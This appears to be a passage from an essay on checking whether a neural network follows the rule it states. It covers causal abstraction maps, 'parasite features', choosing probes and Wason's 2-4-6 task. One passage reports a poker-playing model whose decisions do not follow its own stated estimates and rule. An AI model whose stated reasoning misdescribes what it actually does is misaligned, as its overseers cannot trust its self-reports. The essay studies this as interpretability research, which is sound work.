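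1. The inputs form a countable set, so someone could in principle list them one by one. Texts and digital images qualify.
2. No two inputs produce the same state in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable of the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
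5. The network gives the right output on every input.

These are mild assumptions for a language model. Sutter and colleagues proved that an untrained transformer satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, ignoring rounding. The third can fail in a model with a very large vocabulary, but rarely does in practice.

The XOR networks show how the theorem works. The AND-NOT network breaks the second assumption, because its middle layer has the same state for (0, 0) and (1, 1). This is why no alignment map could make it pass as the OR/NAND version. But suppose we add a third middle unit that copies *a*, and the final unit ignores it. The network still computes XOR by the AND-NOT steps, but its four middle states are now all different. We can then build the map as follows:

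1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. Translate each middle state into its number written three times, so that (0, 0) becomes (1, 1, 1) and the input (1, 1) becomes (4, 4, 4).
2. Let the first coordinate stand for "*a* OR *b*", which is 0 if the number is 1 and 1 otherwise. Let the second stand for "*a* NAND *b*", which is 0 if the number is 4 and 1 otherwise. The third coordinate stands for nothing.
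3. Take (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap the first coordinate. The result is (4, 1, 1), which no input produces. Here "*a* OR *b*" and "*a* NAND *b*" are both 1, so the OR/NAND version predicts the output 1.
4. Translate (4, 1, 1) back into any unused network state from which the final unit outputs 1. The map is free to do this, since no ordinary input needs that combination.

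Of the 4³ = 64 combinations of numbers, four come from ordinary inputs and the other 60 arise only through swaps. The map sends each of the 60 to a state that gives the answer the OR/NAND version predicts, so it works as a lookup table. The network's middle layer only keeps the inputs distinct. The general proof uses the same method for infinitely many inputs and relies on there being more real numbers than inputs.

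Without limits on how network states may be mapped to an algorithm's steps, passing a causal abstraction test shows only that the network and the algorithm give the same outputs. A behavioural test shows the same thing with much less work. Anyone who holds that the steps a network takes determine which rule it implements therefore has to say which maps are legitimate and why.

*Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, a forum post, contrasts Putnam's rock with a computer chip. Engineers settle which voltages in a chip count as 0 and 1 before they run any program, and the translation stays the same whatever they run. For the rock, someone who already knows the computation supplies the translation afterwards. The XOR map has the same fault, since we built it by looking up what the OR/NAND version would predict for each swap.

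### Random networks that pass

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained several maps. They compared maps that only select whole neurons, linear maps of the kind used in distributed alignment search, and non-linear maps made from a reversible neural network.

The first task was hierarchical equality, tested on a network with three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, IIA for the two algorithms that compare pairs dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network computes the equalities early and then combines them. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. In a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80% in the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing.

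The first-object algorithm stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, because the hidden states still seem to contain the first object's identity, so the result may not be the success for the method that it appears to be.

Another of their tasks resembles the XOR pair more closely, because two different algorithms compute the same function. There are three pairs of objects, and P, Q and R mean that the first, second and third pairs match, respectively. One algorithm computes "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and the other computes "Q and (P or R)". Linear maps fitted the second algorithm better, particularly in later layers, where IIA for the first approached 50%. Non-linear maps fitted both almost perfectly in every layer, so the fit no longer distinguished them.

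In the language experiment, Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The candidate algorithm has a single variable for the order of the names. If the sentence reads "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Juana gave it to", the order is ABAB and the algorithm outputs the second name. If Kristi is the giver, the order is ABBA and it outputs the first. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet Sutter and colleagues found non-linear maps that aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and with perfect IIA when the models were untrained. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A model with random weights cannot solve it, so perfect IIA cannot be evidence that the model runs the algorithm.

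The results also changed during training. The largest model began to get the names right at about step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers gave near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training, while maps with one or two layers did so only later. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps measure what the model has learned, but say they cannot justify it formally. The IIA of linear maps was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so these maps may be learning part of the task too.

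### Testing the map on new inputs

A defender of causal abstraction can reply that a map with an entry for every swap has only memorised the test. Sutter and colleagues accept this description of their proof, which they call an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem does not guarantee that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. The obvious remedy is to fit the map on one set of inputs and test it on another. This also answers Petroncini's complaint, because the translation is then fixed before the test.

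In the main language experiment, the training and test sets shared no sentences but did share names, so the researchers repeated it on the largest model with entirely different names for testing. Even complex maps now failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still reached perfect IIA and the linear map did reasonably well. The new test therefore distinguished the model that can do the task from the one that can't, which the original test had not done.

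The small random network is a harder case for this reply. Each object in hierarchical equality is a list of four random numbers, so practically every object in the test set was new, and IIA still exceeded 80%. The map cannot have memorised those objects, so it had probably learned to compare them itself, using activations that preserved enough information about the input. Testing on new inputs can detect a map that stores answers, but not one that computes the variable by a general method.

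The same doubt applies to the trained Pythia model. Perfect IIA on new names could mean that the model computes the order of the names, or that the model only stores the names in sequence and the map computes their order. The linear map's score favours the first explanation, because a linear map can compute much less by itself.

### The dispute over dormant directions

Limiting researchers to linear maps seems sensible because a linear map has no room for a table of answers, but linear maps can mislead in another way. Makelov and colleagues disagreed with Wu and colleagues about this in 2024, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute.

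A hypothetical layer has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the input has a certain feature and −1 if it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it is 0 on every ordinary input, although the output would switch if it rose to 1. The base state is (−1, 0) and the source state is (1, 0). An intervention replaces the part of the base state that lies along a chosen direction with the corresponding part of the source state.

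| Direction of the swap | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | unchanged |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | unchanged |
| Diagonal between them | (0, 1) | switches |

The source differs from the base by (2, 0), which is the sum of (1, 1) along the diagonal and (1, −1) across it. A swap along the diagonal adds only (1, 1). This carries a signal from the first coordinate, which the rest of the network doesn't use, into the second, which is normally inactive. As a result, the feature seems to control the output.

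Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions and judged these interventions unfaithful because they exploit the network's null space, the directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues answered that a genuine feature may also lie partly in the null space. Suppose ordinary inputs gave (1, 1) with the feature and (−1, −1) without it, and later layers still read only the second coordinate. The diagonal would then be the natural direction for the feature. A swap along it would turn (−1, −1) into (1, 1), the state the network reaches without intervention when the feature is present. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating interventions, and that they depend on the definition of causality.

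Wu and colleagues seem to be right that using the null space is not a fault in itself. The two cases differ in whether the coordinate that later layers read varies with the feature during ordinary runs. It varies when the states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but in the other case it is always 0.

### A neuron that does nothing

Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that the same kind of illusion can arise without any dormant direction. They imagine a language model that handles English verbs correctly, writing "is" after "The key next to the counter" and "are" after "The keys next to the counter". A direction in the model controls whether the verb is singular or plural. They then add a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. Because this neuron has no outgoing connections, the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input.

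An alignment map can nevertheless join the neuron's direction to the one that controls verb number. If we then swap "the woman" into a sentence about "the man", the verb becomes plural, as though the model followed the rule "masculine subjects take *is*, feminine subjects take *are*". Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It combines two directions that have nothing to do with each other in the model's own computation:

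- a *discriminative direction*, along which states with and without some property fall into separate groups;
- a *steering direction*, along which pushing the state far enough one way or the other determines the output.

Real models already contain directions that separate inputs by properties irrelevant to the task, so no neuron needs to be added. The steering direction can be one that the model uses all the time, unlike the dormant coordinate.

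A formula for the swap shows why linear maps allow this. If a linear map assigns one coordinate to the variable, swapping that coordinate changes the base state to

h_new = h_base + ⟨r, h_source − h_base⟩ w

The angle brackets measure how far the source differs from the base along the direction *r*, and the swap moves the state by that amount along *w*. Under a rotation, *r* and *w* are the same direction. Under other linear maps they can differ, and *w* can be very long, because the only requirement is that ⟨r, w⟩ = 1. A swap can therefore measure a difference in gender and use it to change verb number.

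For example, suppose the gender coordinate is between 0.95 and 1.05 for feminine subjects and between −1.05 and −0.95 for masculine ones. All the subjects are singular, with a number coordinate of −3. The verb is singular whenever the number coordinate is below −1 and plural whenever it is above 1. Suppose also that the gender and number directions are perpendicular. Let *r* be the gender direction, and let *w* be the gender direction plus λ times the number direction. If λ = 3, swapping a feminine source into a masculine base raises the number coordinate by about 6, to about 3, and the verb becomes plural. Swapping between two masculine subjects changes the number coordinate by at most 0.3, so the verb stays singular.

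The theorem in *Parasite Features* says when such a λ exists. Let *m* be the greatest distance of any ordinary state from 0 along the steering direction, *t* the steering threshold, and *g* the smallest distance between an ordinary state and that threshold. Let *d* be the threshold that separates the two groups along the discriminative direction, and *s* the largest spread within a group. For perpendicular directions, λ has to satisfy

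(m + t) / 2d < λ < g / s

The left side makes the push between groups strong enough to cross the steering threshold, and the right side keeps swaps within a group from crossing it. In the example, λ can be anything between about 2.1 and 20. If the directions are not perpendicular, the formula for λ changes, but a suitable value still exists whenever they are not parallel and the left side is smaller than the right. The inequality is easy to satisfy when groups are tight and well separated, as they often are in trained networks.

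To look for parasites in practice, the researchers used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. These maps rotate the whole state, then apply an invertible linear map to two of its coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they made a subject's gender control the verb's number in sentence pairs held out from fitting. This is clearly not the model's real rule, because its ordinary output after "The woman next to the counter" is still "is".

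In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar map let the topic of a review control its sentiment, tying entertainment to positive reviews and food to negative ones. Swapping the topic of "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into the same sentence about a concert was therefore meant to push the model towards calling the concert review negative. On test reviews containing only words not used to fit the map, such swaps multiplied the probability of the target label relative to the other label by 37. Testing on new inputs does not expose this parasitic map, because the model's own representations of food, entertainment and sentiment extend to new words.

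### Carrying the one

A parasite is dangerous when it imitates an algorithm people expect. The school method for adding two-digit numbers is to add the ones digits, add the tens digits, and carry a one if the ones digits sum to more than 9. A standard benchmark for interpretability methods lists the carry as a plausible variable inside language models. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of these sums right, so its outputs almost always match those of the school method.

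The interchange intervention replaces the base sum's carry with the source sum's. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which has none, the model should answer 81. Rotations had failed to produce this effect, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded on sums held out from fitting, most strongly at layer 20. A researcher who looked only at intervention accuracy would conclude that Llama carries the one and stores the carry there.

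Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested that conclusion by removing the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found and letting the model finish the computation. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces at the same layer, accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The subspace that seemed to hold the carry was therefore almost unnecessary for adding, although removing it did slightly more harm than removing a random one usually does.

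Ablation alone isn't enough to determine whether a language model normally uses a part, because the model can compensate for its removal. If Llama stores the carry in several places, removing one copy might have little effect even if the model normally uses that copy.

The researchers also examined the *intervention landscape* by moving the state to different points on the plane formed by the map's two special coordinates and recording how the answer changed. They first did this for ordinary agreement between subject and verb, which the Pythia model does perform. Singular prompts lay in the region where the model gives a singular verb, and plural prompts lay in the plural region. For the carry, however, sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer rose or fell by 10 along the other. The ordinary prompts all lay in a region where the answer did not change,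 so whether a sum had a carry did not determine its position along the direction that controls the answer.

This picture is good evidence of a parasite, but it shows only two dimensions, and perpendicular directions suggest independence without defining it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues admit that they have no full definition of when two directions operate independently inside a network. They offer two conditions that should normally be sufficient. One is that the directions concern unrelated features of the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction does not affect the boundary set by the steering direction. Carrying and a change of 10 in the answer are plainly related in arithmetic, so the case for independence here depends on what happens inside the model.

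A further experiment makes that case much stronger. The researchers fitted new maps at the same layer so that swapping the carry would change the answer by 1, 2, and so on up to 9. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. So an account in which carrying adds 7 to the total passes nearly as well as the school method, even though a model that added 7 would get its sums wrong.

If Llama's self-explanation described the school method, the original alignment would seem to confirm it. The later checks remove that support, but they don't show that the explanation is false, because Llama might still encode the carry non-linearly or somewhere else. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction about refusals. An experiment that makes a model refuse by changing its activations shows that intervening there changes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that the experimenters have found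 *the* refusal mechanism.

### Choosing maps and controls

Rotations are safer than general linear maps because they cannot amplify a small difference. In the example with gender and verb number, a single-coordinate swap under a rotation could move the number coordinate by only about 1, but it needed to move by more than 4. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for rotations. This version requires the groups to be much further apart, with *d* greater than *m* + *t*, and limits the spread within each group. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations made gender control verb number about as well as the more flexible maps did. The researchers leave open whether those rotations relied on parasites.

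Strict limits on the map can also hide a correct explanation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues point to strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, such as days of the week, which are arranged around a circle. A researcher who permits only linear maps has assumed an answer to how the network stores information, which is partly what the research is meant to discover. A similar argument about how powerful diagnostic classifiers should be was never resolved. Sutter, Minder and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

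An untrained copy of the network is a useful baseline, as scrambled labels are in tests of self-explanations. Comparing against it would have exposed the non-linear maps for the Pythia models. It is less likely to expose a parasite, which relies on directions that training created. A random network has no reliable direction for making verbs plural, so the map would probably score badly there and well on the trained model, as it would for a genuine feature.

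For parasites, a better control is to fit the same kind of map to a rule that the network certainly does not follow, as the researchers did when they made the carry add 7. If an absurd rule scores as high as a plausible one, the plausible rule's high score gives it little support. If the absurd rule scores poorly, we can conclude less, because it may have failed for an unrelated reason, such as the lack of a suitable steering direction. The control also requires knowing beforehand that a rule is absurd. This is easy for arithmetic and English grammar, but harder for tasks where nobody knows how the network reaches its answers, which are the tasks where a self-explanation would be most useful.

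## Which inputs tell candidate rules apart

Tests of outputs need the same comparison with rival rules, because a probe can favour one candidate rule over another only if the two rules predict different outputs for it. Bayes' theorem makes this exact. If A and B are candidate rules and *o* is the output the network gives, then

odds of A over B after the probe = odds before × P(*o* | A) / P(*o* | B)

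If both rules give the observed output the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. All informative probes are in the rules' *region of disagreement*, which for the two lizard rules consists of texts that contain "zyrpluk" but not "lizard".

### Random texts, minimal pairs and adversarial edits

Researchers usually test a network on held-out inputs, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. Suppose the texts are five words long, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 words that includes "zyrpluk". About one text in 200 then falls in the region of disagreement. Random texts are a weak test even for ruling out much cruder rules, since a network that always answers "False" would agree with the lizard rule on 99.5% of them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites work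 by D'Amour and colleagues, who found that a single training procedure can produce networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently under stress tests.

A minimal pair consists of two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "a lizard slept here" and "a gecko slept here". If the network answers "True" to the first and "False" to the second, it isn't following the rule "mentions a reptile". The swapped word must have changed the answer, because nothing else differs. But a minimal pair tests only a difference that somebody thought of, and nobody would think to try a nonsense word like "zyrpluk". *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar criticism of benchmarks that compare grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. Linguistic theory guides the choice of sentences, so the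 benchmarks may miss failures that nobody expected.

Adversarial edits, like those in ArticulateRules, change an input in ways likely to cause the network to make mistakes. For the lizard rule, a tester might try "lizrad", "LIZARD" or "lizards". To score the answers, the tester must know how the rule applies to the edited text, which is not always clear. For example, whether "lizards" contains the word "lizard" depends on how the rule treats plurals.

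### Searching for disagreement

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, found a way to search for probes without knowing the right answer. They wanted to know which of several image-recognition networks best predicts how people see. Networks that are accurate on ordinary test images mostly agree with each other there, so those images cannot settle the question. Golan and colleagues therefore generated images on which two networks disagree. For networks A and B and the digits 7 and 3, a simple version of their score for an image *x* is

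min { P_A(7 | *x*), P_B(3 | *x*) }

The score is high only if A is confident that the image shows a 7 and B is confident that it shows a 3. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score. A person then looks at the image, and their answer counts against at least one of the networks because it cannot match both.

Thirty people judged 720 such images, made using pairs drawn from nine networks, along with 100 ordinary handwritten digits. A network that had learned what each digit looks like predicted their judgements best overall. On the ordinary digits alone, it did worse than networks that had only learned to tell digits apart, so a comparison using only ordinary images would have favoured different networks.

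The method works for text too. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues asked 100 people which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter, and compared their choices with those of nine language models. With random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. With pairs chosen because two models disagreed, many differences appeared. GPT-2 rated "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" as more probable than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". Another model, ELECTRA, rated the sentence about rust as more probable, and all ten people who saw the pair chose it. The differences between models grew when the researchers altered sentences word by word to increase disagreement.

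In these studies, the networks are the candidate rules and people are the system under investigation. To test a network's self-explanation, we can reverse the roles, so that the candidates are stated rules and the network is the system under investigation. If the candidates are "contains lizard" and "contains lizard or zyrpluk", it is easy to find an input that tells them apart. It is harder to think of the second candidate, and searching for inputs doesn't help with that. One remedy is *query by committee*, in which a tester trains several models on the same examples and probes the inputs on which they disagree. The disagreements show where the examples leave the rule open, but they won't reveal the second candidate if none of the models has learned to respond to "zyrpluk".

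A tester can also turn the self-explanation into a program and search for inputs on which the program and the network disagree. This doesn't require a rival rule, but the search needs something to guide it. If "zyrp" alone makes the network slightly more likely to answer "True", the search can build up the rest of the word. If the network responds only to the complete word, the search has to find one string among the roughly 8 billion with seven letters.

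Results on such probes are also easy to misread. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made 1,008 images on which pairs of four modern classifiers disagreed, all trained to withstand small malicious changes to an image. On the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier predicted people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants predicted them about 85 to 87% of the time.

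The average had to be about 50%, because participants chose between two categories and the two classifiers favoured opposite ones on each image, so every choice made one right and the other wrong. Figures near 50% are therefore not evidence of pure guessing. The informative result is that no classifier did clearly better than the others. Another 17 classifiers that played no part in making the images give a fairer measure of the gap between classifiers and people. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Probes chosen for disagreement are good for comparing two candidates, but scores on them do not estimate how often either candidate is right over the whole domain.

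### Simplified networks on new inputs

An account of a network's steps also implies something about its outputs on new inputs, and that implication can be wrong. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested a common way of arriving at such accounts. Researchers simplify a network's internal states, for example by keeping only the directions in which they vary most, and then work out an algorithm from the simplified states. Friedman and colleagues put the simplified states back into the network and ran it as a stand-in for the original.

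They used small transformers trained to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. To find the opening bracket that needs closing, an attention head compares a list of 32 numbers for the current position, called the query, with a similar list for each earlier position, called a key. The researchers built three kinds of stand-in:

- *Dimensionality reduction* kept only the main directions of variation among the keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences.
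- *Clustering* sorted those keys and queries into groups and replaced each new one with the centre of the nearest group.
- *One-hot attention* made the head use only the best-matching position, instead of spreading its attention over several.

The stand-in with only four dimensions left made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns that occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect but the stand-in often departed from it, so someone relying on the stand-in would have underestimated the network. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A stand-in with eight dimensions got some cases wrong at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. One-hot attention matched the original closely except at these greater depths, where it did slightly better, so someone relying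 on it would have slightly overestimated the network.

The simplified states seem to have preserved coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the network needed for new patterns. Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained on Java code. Simplifying one attention head left 75% of the predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in other programming languages. They found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting. The networks were small, and fitting the simplification to more varied data might have narrowed the gaps. Even so, the study shows that a stand-in made from the network's own states can agree with the network almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still make large errors on new ones.

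Later work found the same problem with circuits in larger models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made several variants of each of four tasks, changing the wording or difficulty but not the task itself. They extracted a circuit from each variant and tested it on the others. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven neither did. One task lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

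A circuit may fail to transfer because the model uses a different mechanism for the new inputs or because the circuit was incomplete. Faithfulness scores can also mislead. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that a circuit that is faithful on average can score badly on individual inputs, usually because of how the score is calculated rather than because important connections are missing. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), the usual faithfulness scores sometimes ranked a circuit above another that behaved better on held-out inputs. For one group of these misranked pairs, choosing the higher-scoring circuit lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

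### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Testers also miss the inputs on which candidate rules disagree when they try only examples that fit their own guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason showed this. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He answered yes or no to each. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, and get a yes both times. But the rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". A yes to 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the guess was too narrow.

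Only six people got the rule right on their first announcement, although 21 eventually did. Wason calculated the ratio of triples people tried that contradicted their current guess to triples that fitted it. This ratio averaged 1.79 among those whose first announcement was right and 0.24 among the others.

A tester who tries only triples that fit the favoured rule cannot discover that the rule is too narrow, however many triples they try. If H is the set of inputs that fit the favoured rule and T is the set that fit the true rule, the favoured rule is too narrow when H lies wholly inside T. Every probe from H then gets a yes, because it is also in T. The two rules differ only on inputs outside H, which this tester never tries. Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing positive cases can, however, refute a rule that is too broad. The table shows how this works for a network whose stated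 rule is "contains lizard".

| When the network actually answers True | Probe that the stated rule marks True | Probe that the stated rule marks False |
|---|---|---|
| text contains "lizard" or "zyrpluk" | can't expose the error | "zyrpluk slept here" exposes it |
| text begins with "lizard" | "a lizard slept here" exposes it | can't expose the error |
| text begins with any reptile's name | "a lizard slept here" exposes it | "gecko slept here" exposes it |

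Some tests of self-explanations can detect only one kind of error. Pres and colleagues tried requests that Llama would refuse according to the rule it stated, which could show that the rule was too broad but not that it was too narrow.

### Giving the task to language models

Developers increasingly use language models to write probes, so it matters whether the models test rules as Wason's participants did. Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of the task to 11 models. Each game began with a triple that fitted four rules, including the hidden one. For 45 turns, the model alternated between stating its best guess and proposing a triple to test, and it succeeded if any guess was right. In one example, the hidden rule was "all even" and the starting triple was 12, −36, −36. The model guessed that the last two numbers had to be equal and tested 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6. Both fitted the hidden rule,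 so the model kept its guess, which testing 2, 4, 6 would have refuted.

Every model proposed more triples that fitted its guess than contradicted it. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without written reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then tried two sets of instructions developed for people. *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to pick a feature of the last example and test a triple that is opposite in that respect. *Dual-Goal* asks it to find two rules, one for triples that fit and one for those that don't.

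| Average success rate | Ordinary instructions | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models that reason before answering | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models that answer directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Dual-Goal therefore helped only the reasoning models. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on tests produced under Think-in-Opposites. These models did better even without the instructions, and some of the improvement carried over to a different game, in which the task is to work out which objects switch on a machine.

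Better-chosen tests were only one cause of success. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, although its ratio of contradicting to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Most of the hidden rules were also broad, and testing only positive cases works worst on broad rules. Still, an automated auditor that mostly checks whether a stated rule's positive cases come out positive will miss the kind of error that "zyrpluk" represents.

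### A different rule or a slip

If a well-chosen probe produces an answer that contradicts the stated rule, the network may follow another rule, or it may follow the stated rule and have slipped on this input. The input may also be one that the rule was never meant to cover. In the odds formula, the strength of the evidence for a rival rule depends on how often the network slips. If it slips on 5% of inputs, an answer that matches the rival rule but not the stated one favours the rival by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. If it slips on 30%, the odds are only about 2.3 to 1. Networks probably slip more often on strange inputs than on ordinary ones, which makes the best probes for separating rules harder to interpret.

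One check is to run the same input repeatedly. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an error that appears once in 20 runs looks like a slip, and one that appears every time looks like a rule. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) makes this distinction by splitting a model's error into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which differs between runs. Its main measure is variance as a share of total error. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) objects that when the most common answer to a question is correct, the measure counts all the error as variance, however rarely the model goes wrong. A tester should therefore also report how often each answer occurs.

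But a slip can be repeatable. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), many of a model's mistakes in school mathematics were systematic, and the researchers could detect some of them in its internal states before it wrote the first step of its solution. A network without random sampling repeats its mistakes whenever it gets the same input, so it's more useful to vary the input and see whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose a network misses the word "lizard" in a long text. If it always misses the word after the first fifty words and never within them, then "contains lizard in the first fifty words" describes the network better than the stated rule does. If the misses are scattered and become gradually more common as texts get longer, a slip is more likely. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) found gradual failures in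 models that understood formal rules but lost track of their place when applying them over many steps.

Counting errors by type also helps. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) had models replace words in a text according to given rules. It counts three kinds of error separately: failing to make a required replacement correctly, changing a word that no rule covered, and losing one's place in the text. Applying the wrong rule accounted for only 14% of the failed replacements.

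If a model writes out its working, the tester can see where it went wrong. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) had a poker-playing model state its estimates and its rule before each decision. About 38% of its errors came from bad estimates, and 29% were borderline cases. In the other 33%, the model stated plausible estimates and the correct rule, then made a decision that didn't follow from them. In one case, it put its chance of winning at 0.42 and its rule was to raise above 0.217, but it only called. These errors consistently went in the cautious direction, which makes them look less like slips in applying a known rule. A rule such as "when the hand feels weak, don't raise" would predict them better than the rule the model stated, so the stated rule is at best incomplete. A second model made such errors in only 8.4% of cases.

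Evidence from inside the network can support the claim that an error is a slip. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied why language models sometimes write the wrong number of closing parentheses in code. In CodeLlama-7b, a single attention head favoured the right number almost 100% of the time, while the whole model was right 96% of the time. The model evidently contained a part that handled the task correctly, but less reliable parts sometimes outweighed it. Strengthening the reliable parts raised accuracy in all seven models studied, in some cases from 0% to about 100%.

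The evidence for a slip is good in CodeLlama but weaker in GPT-2 Small, which never closed four parentheses correctly. None of GPT-2 Small's attention heads or neurons was reliable on more than two of the four versions of the task. The researchers chose to strengthen parts that favoured right answers, so the improved model may follow a rule that the original did not.

### Cases the rule was never meant to cover

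Golan and colleagues generated images designed to make networks disagree. Many looked like noise to people, although the networks classified them as digits with high confidence. Reznik and colleagues argue that such images are a less direct test, because training teaches a classifier to tell kinds of object apart, not necessarily to recognise that no object is present. They used an image generator to produce pictures that people could still classify. However, their argument does not fully explain the earlier result, because one of the networks in that study had also been trained on images without digits and still classified the noise as digits.

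When a rule is stated in words, a tester can check whether people who understand it agree about what it implies. If half of them think "lizardfish" contains the word "lizard" and half don't, the network's answer is weak evidence of whether it follows the rule. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, applied a similar idea to the written specification that OpenAI trains its models to follow. They compared five OpenAI models on requests that forced a choice between two values. Where the models disagreed most, language-model judges found fault with all five responses in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where the models disagreed least. The researchers found that many of these cases involved principles that contradicted each other or were open to interpretation. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time,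 and they often disagreed because they read the specification differently.

Anyone defending a self-explanation can dismiss a failed probe by saying afterwards that the rule was not meant to cover it. To prevent this, the tester has to decide before running the network which inputs the rule covers and what it predicts for them. For "LIZARD", this means deciding whether capitals matter. For a text that contains "zyrpluk" but not "lizard", the rule predicts "False" as long as the domain includes invented words. If the network outputs "True" for this text and for every other tested text that contains "zyrpluk" but not "lizard", a random error no longer plausibly explains the result.

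## How many probes are enough

Suppose a network's output matches its stated rule on every probe. The strength of this evidence about untested inputs depends on how the tester chose the probes and which rival rules are possible.

### Random probes

A tester can draw probes at random, each independently of the others, from a fixed source of inputs. Let *e* be the share of inputs from that source on which the stated rule and the network disagree. One probe misses the disagreement with probability 1 − *e*, so *n* probes all miss it with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. To keep that probability at or below some level *d*, we need

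*n* ≥ ln(1/*d*) / −ln(1 − *e*) ≈ ln(1/*d*) / *e*

The approximation works because −ln(1 − *e*) is close to *e* when *e* is small. For *e* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.05, the formula gives 3.0 / 0.001, or roughly 3,000 probes. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the domain, so 3,000 random texts are as informative about a source of 10¹⁵ texts as about a source of a million.

Small tests can miss differences between rules. In Baer and colleagues' study, people predicted how an AI would label 20 curves. A rule that labeled 14% of such curves differently from the AI would still have matched it on all 20 about 5% of the time.

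The 5% is the chance that the probes miss a disagreement of a given size, not the chance that a rule that passes is wrong. Suppose 1,000 models each output a rule, 100 of which are exactly right, and the other 900 each disagree with their network on 0.1% of inputs. After 3,000 probes per rule, all 100 correct rules pass and so do about 45 of the wrong ones, so about 31% of the rules that pass are wrong.

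The formula also requires fresh probes. If developers have already used the probes to train the network or revise the stated rule, a perfect score may show only that the training or revision worked on those inputs.

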